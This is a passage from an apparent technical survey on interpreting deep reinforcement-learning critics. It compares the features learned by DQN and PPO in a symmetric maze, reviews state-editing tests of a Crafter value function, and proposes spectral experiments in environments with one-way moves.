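The most detailed comparison of trained features concerns symmetry. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained a DQN agent and a proximal policy optimisation (PPO) agent on a gridworld version of a labyrinth used in mouse experiments. PPO adjusts the policy directly and uses a critic only to make those adjustments less noisy. The route to the goal contains six two-way choices, and the agents saw the maze from above as an image. The two networks had the same architecture except for their output layers.

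Halvagal and colleagues asked which states each network represents similarly. They call two states equivalent if a symmetry of the task maps one to the other, possibly with relabelled actions. For example, in a 2 × 2 grid with the goal in the top right corner, the top left and bottom right squares are equivalent, because reflecting the grid in the diagonal through the goal swaps them and swaps "up" with "right". For each network, they subtracted the mean feature vector and computed the cosine similarity between states.

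The DQN and PPO agents both solved the maze, but their features differed. The DQN gave similar features to equivalent states but not to states that merely shared a best action, and PPO did the opposite. The overlap between the two groupings is too small to explain this. Only 2.4% of all pairs of states are equivalent, whereas 30% share a best action, and 5% of the pairs that share a best action are also equivalent.

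The DQN also learned from stored past steps, while PPO learned from data collected by its current policy. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent, Deep SARSA(n), which learns values from its current policy's data. In a smaller maze with four choices, this agent grouped states as the DQN did, which is good evidence that the objective matters more than the source of the data.

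The DQN result fits the earlier argument that a critic with a single reward can give mirror-image rooms identical features. Equivalent states have equal optimal values, and Halvagal and colleagues note that in this maze, grouping states by value gives the same groups as grouping them by symmetry. The DQN may therefore have learned little more than how far each state is from the goal. Whether it learned the symmetry or only the distance, an interpreter who mapped the maze from the DQN's features could draw two distant branches in the same place.

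### When a critic shares its encoder with the actor

In the maze, PPO's network grouped states by action even though it contained a critic. The actor (the part that chooses actions) and the critic had separate output layers on top of a shared encoder, the layers that turn an image into features. The encoder's gradient is a weighted sum of a policy-loss term and a value-loss term, and Halvagal and colleagues infer that the policy term dominated. As evidence, they report that PPO's value function was less accurate than the DQN's and that the grouping by action persisted into the critic's own output layers.

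Part of the explanation may be that DQN and PPO use values differently. With γ = 0.99, neighbouring states on the way to the goal differ in value by about 1%. A DQN chooses its actions by comparing values that differ this little, so it has to estimate the differences accurately. In PPO the actor chooses the actions, so the critic can blur the values of neighbouring states, which adds almost nothing to its squared error.

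The inference is plausible but untested, because Halvagal and colleagues did not train PPO in the maze with separate encoders. In CartPole, PPO's actor and critic were separate networks, and again only the DQN gave mirror-image states more similar features than random pairs of states. But CartPole differs from the maze in too many ways for this result to isolate the effect of sharing an encoder. In Pong, where PPO did share its encoder, grouping by action appeared only in the later layers and was strongest in the actor's layers, so a shared encoder does not necessarily group states by action in every layer.

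"Critic features" can therefore refer to features from a critic's own encoder or from one it shares with the actor. In the one-way corridor, if the best action is the same in every state, an actor needs no information about the agent's position, but a critic needs to tell all the states apart to predict a reward at the end. A shared encoder that mostly served the actor could represent the order of the states weakly or not at all, even though the agent behaves perfectly. The theory of which features TD learning converges to does not cover such an encoder, because the policy gradient also changes the features. The fitted latent matrix and its residual test still apply. An interpreter could also train a new critic, with its own encoder, on the finished policy, but its features would describe the environment under this policy, not what the original agent had learned about it.

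The study provides little evidence about non-reversibility. The agents could undo their moves in the maze, although a trained policy that heads straight for the goal seldom does. Cosine similarity is also the same whichever of two states comes first, and it depends on how the network mixes its features. Halvagal and colleagues propose fitting a linear map from each state's features to those of its symmetric partner as a next step. Replacing the partner with the next state turns this into the fit that gives the latent matrix.

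### Editing states in Crafter

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* edits states of the game Crafter, which is non-reversible. In each episode, the agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 points when its health changes. The number of achievements that can still earn a point therefore only falls during an episode.

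The researchers checked whether a PPO critic trained for 10 billion steps gave the edited states values in the order that the game's rules imply.

| Edit | Expected result | States tested | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap inventories between an early and a late state | The late inventory lowers both values | 10,000 pairs | 89% |
| Remove the diamond, the iron pickaxe or both | Highest value with both present | 3,483 | 96% |
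| Remove the iron, the stone pickaxe or both | Highest value with both present | 6,567 | 88% |
| Make a ripe plant unripe | Lower value | 1,883 | 99% |
| Remove water at high and low health and thirst | Largest loss when health is low and thirst high | 9,473 | 82% |

A critic that ranked the four diamond versions at random would agree 25% of the time. A critic that added separate bonuses for the diamond and the pickaxe would also pass, so the agreement does not quite prove that the critic combines the two facts. The inventory result makes this additive explanation less likely, since extra items usually lower the value.

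The tests cover a single training run. The diamond, iron and plant tests also use states from just before the agent collected the item, so they provide more evidence about immediate rewards than about distant parts of the map.

Interventions like these can separate things that normally change together. In Crafter, the inventory grows as the episode goes on. A spectral analysis of recorded episodes might find a slow pattern running from start to finish, but it would not show which part of the observation the critic uses to track progress. Swapping inventories shows that the critic relies heavily on the inventory. The method also doesn't require estimating P, which would be infeasible by counting because Crafter generates a new map for every episode.

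In a spectral comparison, an eigenvector can reveal a room or cycle that nobody expected, along with how long the pattern lasts, whereas each edit to the state tests an ordering that someone thought of in advance. Edits also show only differences that affect the value output. In the two-room example with mirror-image rewards, moving the agent to the matching square in the other room leaves the correct value unchanged, so an accurate critic's output would stay the same even if its features separate the rooms. Edits can also create states that never occur in play, such as a late scene with an early inventory, and the critic's output for those states may reflect only how it happens to extrapolate.

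The two methods could complement each other in explaining why the agent died by walking into lava in 69% of the 10,000 evaluation episodes. Recorded transitions would show that lava is a sink, but not why the agent goes there. The critic's output suggests that the agent does so to avoid further losses. Just before the fatal step, the predicted value was negative in 72% of cases, and lava ends the episode without a penalty. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it did not do this.

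### The missing comparison

Targeted searches of preprints found no study that trains a deep critic on reward in an environment with one-way moves and then compares the critic's features with the complex, singular or Schur subspaces of the policy's transition matrix. The closest studies do only part of this.

*A Novel Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithm for Learning Principal Subspaces* (2022) trains a network to approximate the leading singular subspace of a continuous version of the successor representation (SR). The agent moves randomly through a world with puddles that take longer to cross, which makes the SR matrix asymmetric. But slow regions alone do not make a Markov chain non-reversible. If a puddle only makes each random step more likely to fail, the flows between neighbouring places still balance.

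Tse and Machado compared a network's output with the exact leading eigenvector of the default representation in four grid worlds, with states given as labels, coordinates or images. They used 200,000 transitions from a uniformly random policy, under which grid worlds are usually reversible.

| Study | What the network learns from | Dynamics | What the researchers examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halvagal and colleagues | Reward | Maze with two-way moves | Similarity between feature vectors |
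| *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* | Reward | One-way progress | Value output |
| Ghosh and Bellemare | Its own earlier features | Mostly greedy policy in four rooms | Whether the features are invariant |
| *A Novel Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithm for Learning Principal Subspaces* | The continuous SR | Random movement with slow puddles | Distance from the singular subspace |
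| Tse and Machado | Graph drawing with a reward penalty | Random policy in grid worlds | Match with the leading eigenvector |

Complex eigenvalues do appear in the weights of trained networks. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a small recurrent network to predict the next observation in a task with three states. From states 1 and 2, the agent moves to any of the three with equal probability. From state 3, it returns to the state it came from. Over 30 runs, the network's 3 × 3 recurrent weight matrix had a complex pair of eigenvalues more than three-quarters of the time. Yet the task is reversible once state 3 is split in two according to where the agent came from, so all the eigenvalues of its transition matrix are real. Complex eigenvalues in a network's weights are therefore not evidence that its environment is non-reversible.

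*Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) combines a spectral description with interventions. It applies a real Schur decomposition to recurrent weights, sets some of the couplings between blocks to zero, and reruns the network to see whether its output changes. An interpreter could try the same with a critic's latent matrix by removing one plane of functions from the features and seeing which values change.

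A small environment would be enough for the missing experiment. A grid with one-way doors and a few hundred squares has a transition matrix that a computer can decompose exactly, and a deep critic can still learn the grid from images. The layout matters because the candidate subspaces coincide in some environments. On the eight-state ring with p = 0.9, the constant and the longest waves span the leading three-dimensional subspace for the symmetrised operator, for the singular vectors of the SR and for a Schur basis ordered by real part, so a critic that matched one would match all three. In the five-state corridor with γ = 0.9, by contrast, the two-dimensional Schur and singular subspaces differ by an angle of about 50°, so a critic's features could show which of them it had learned.
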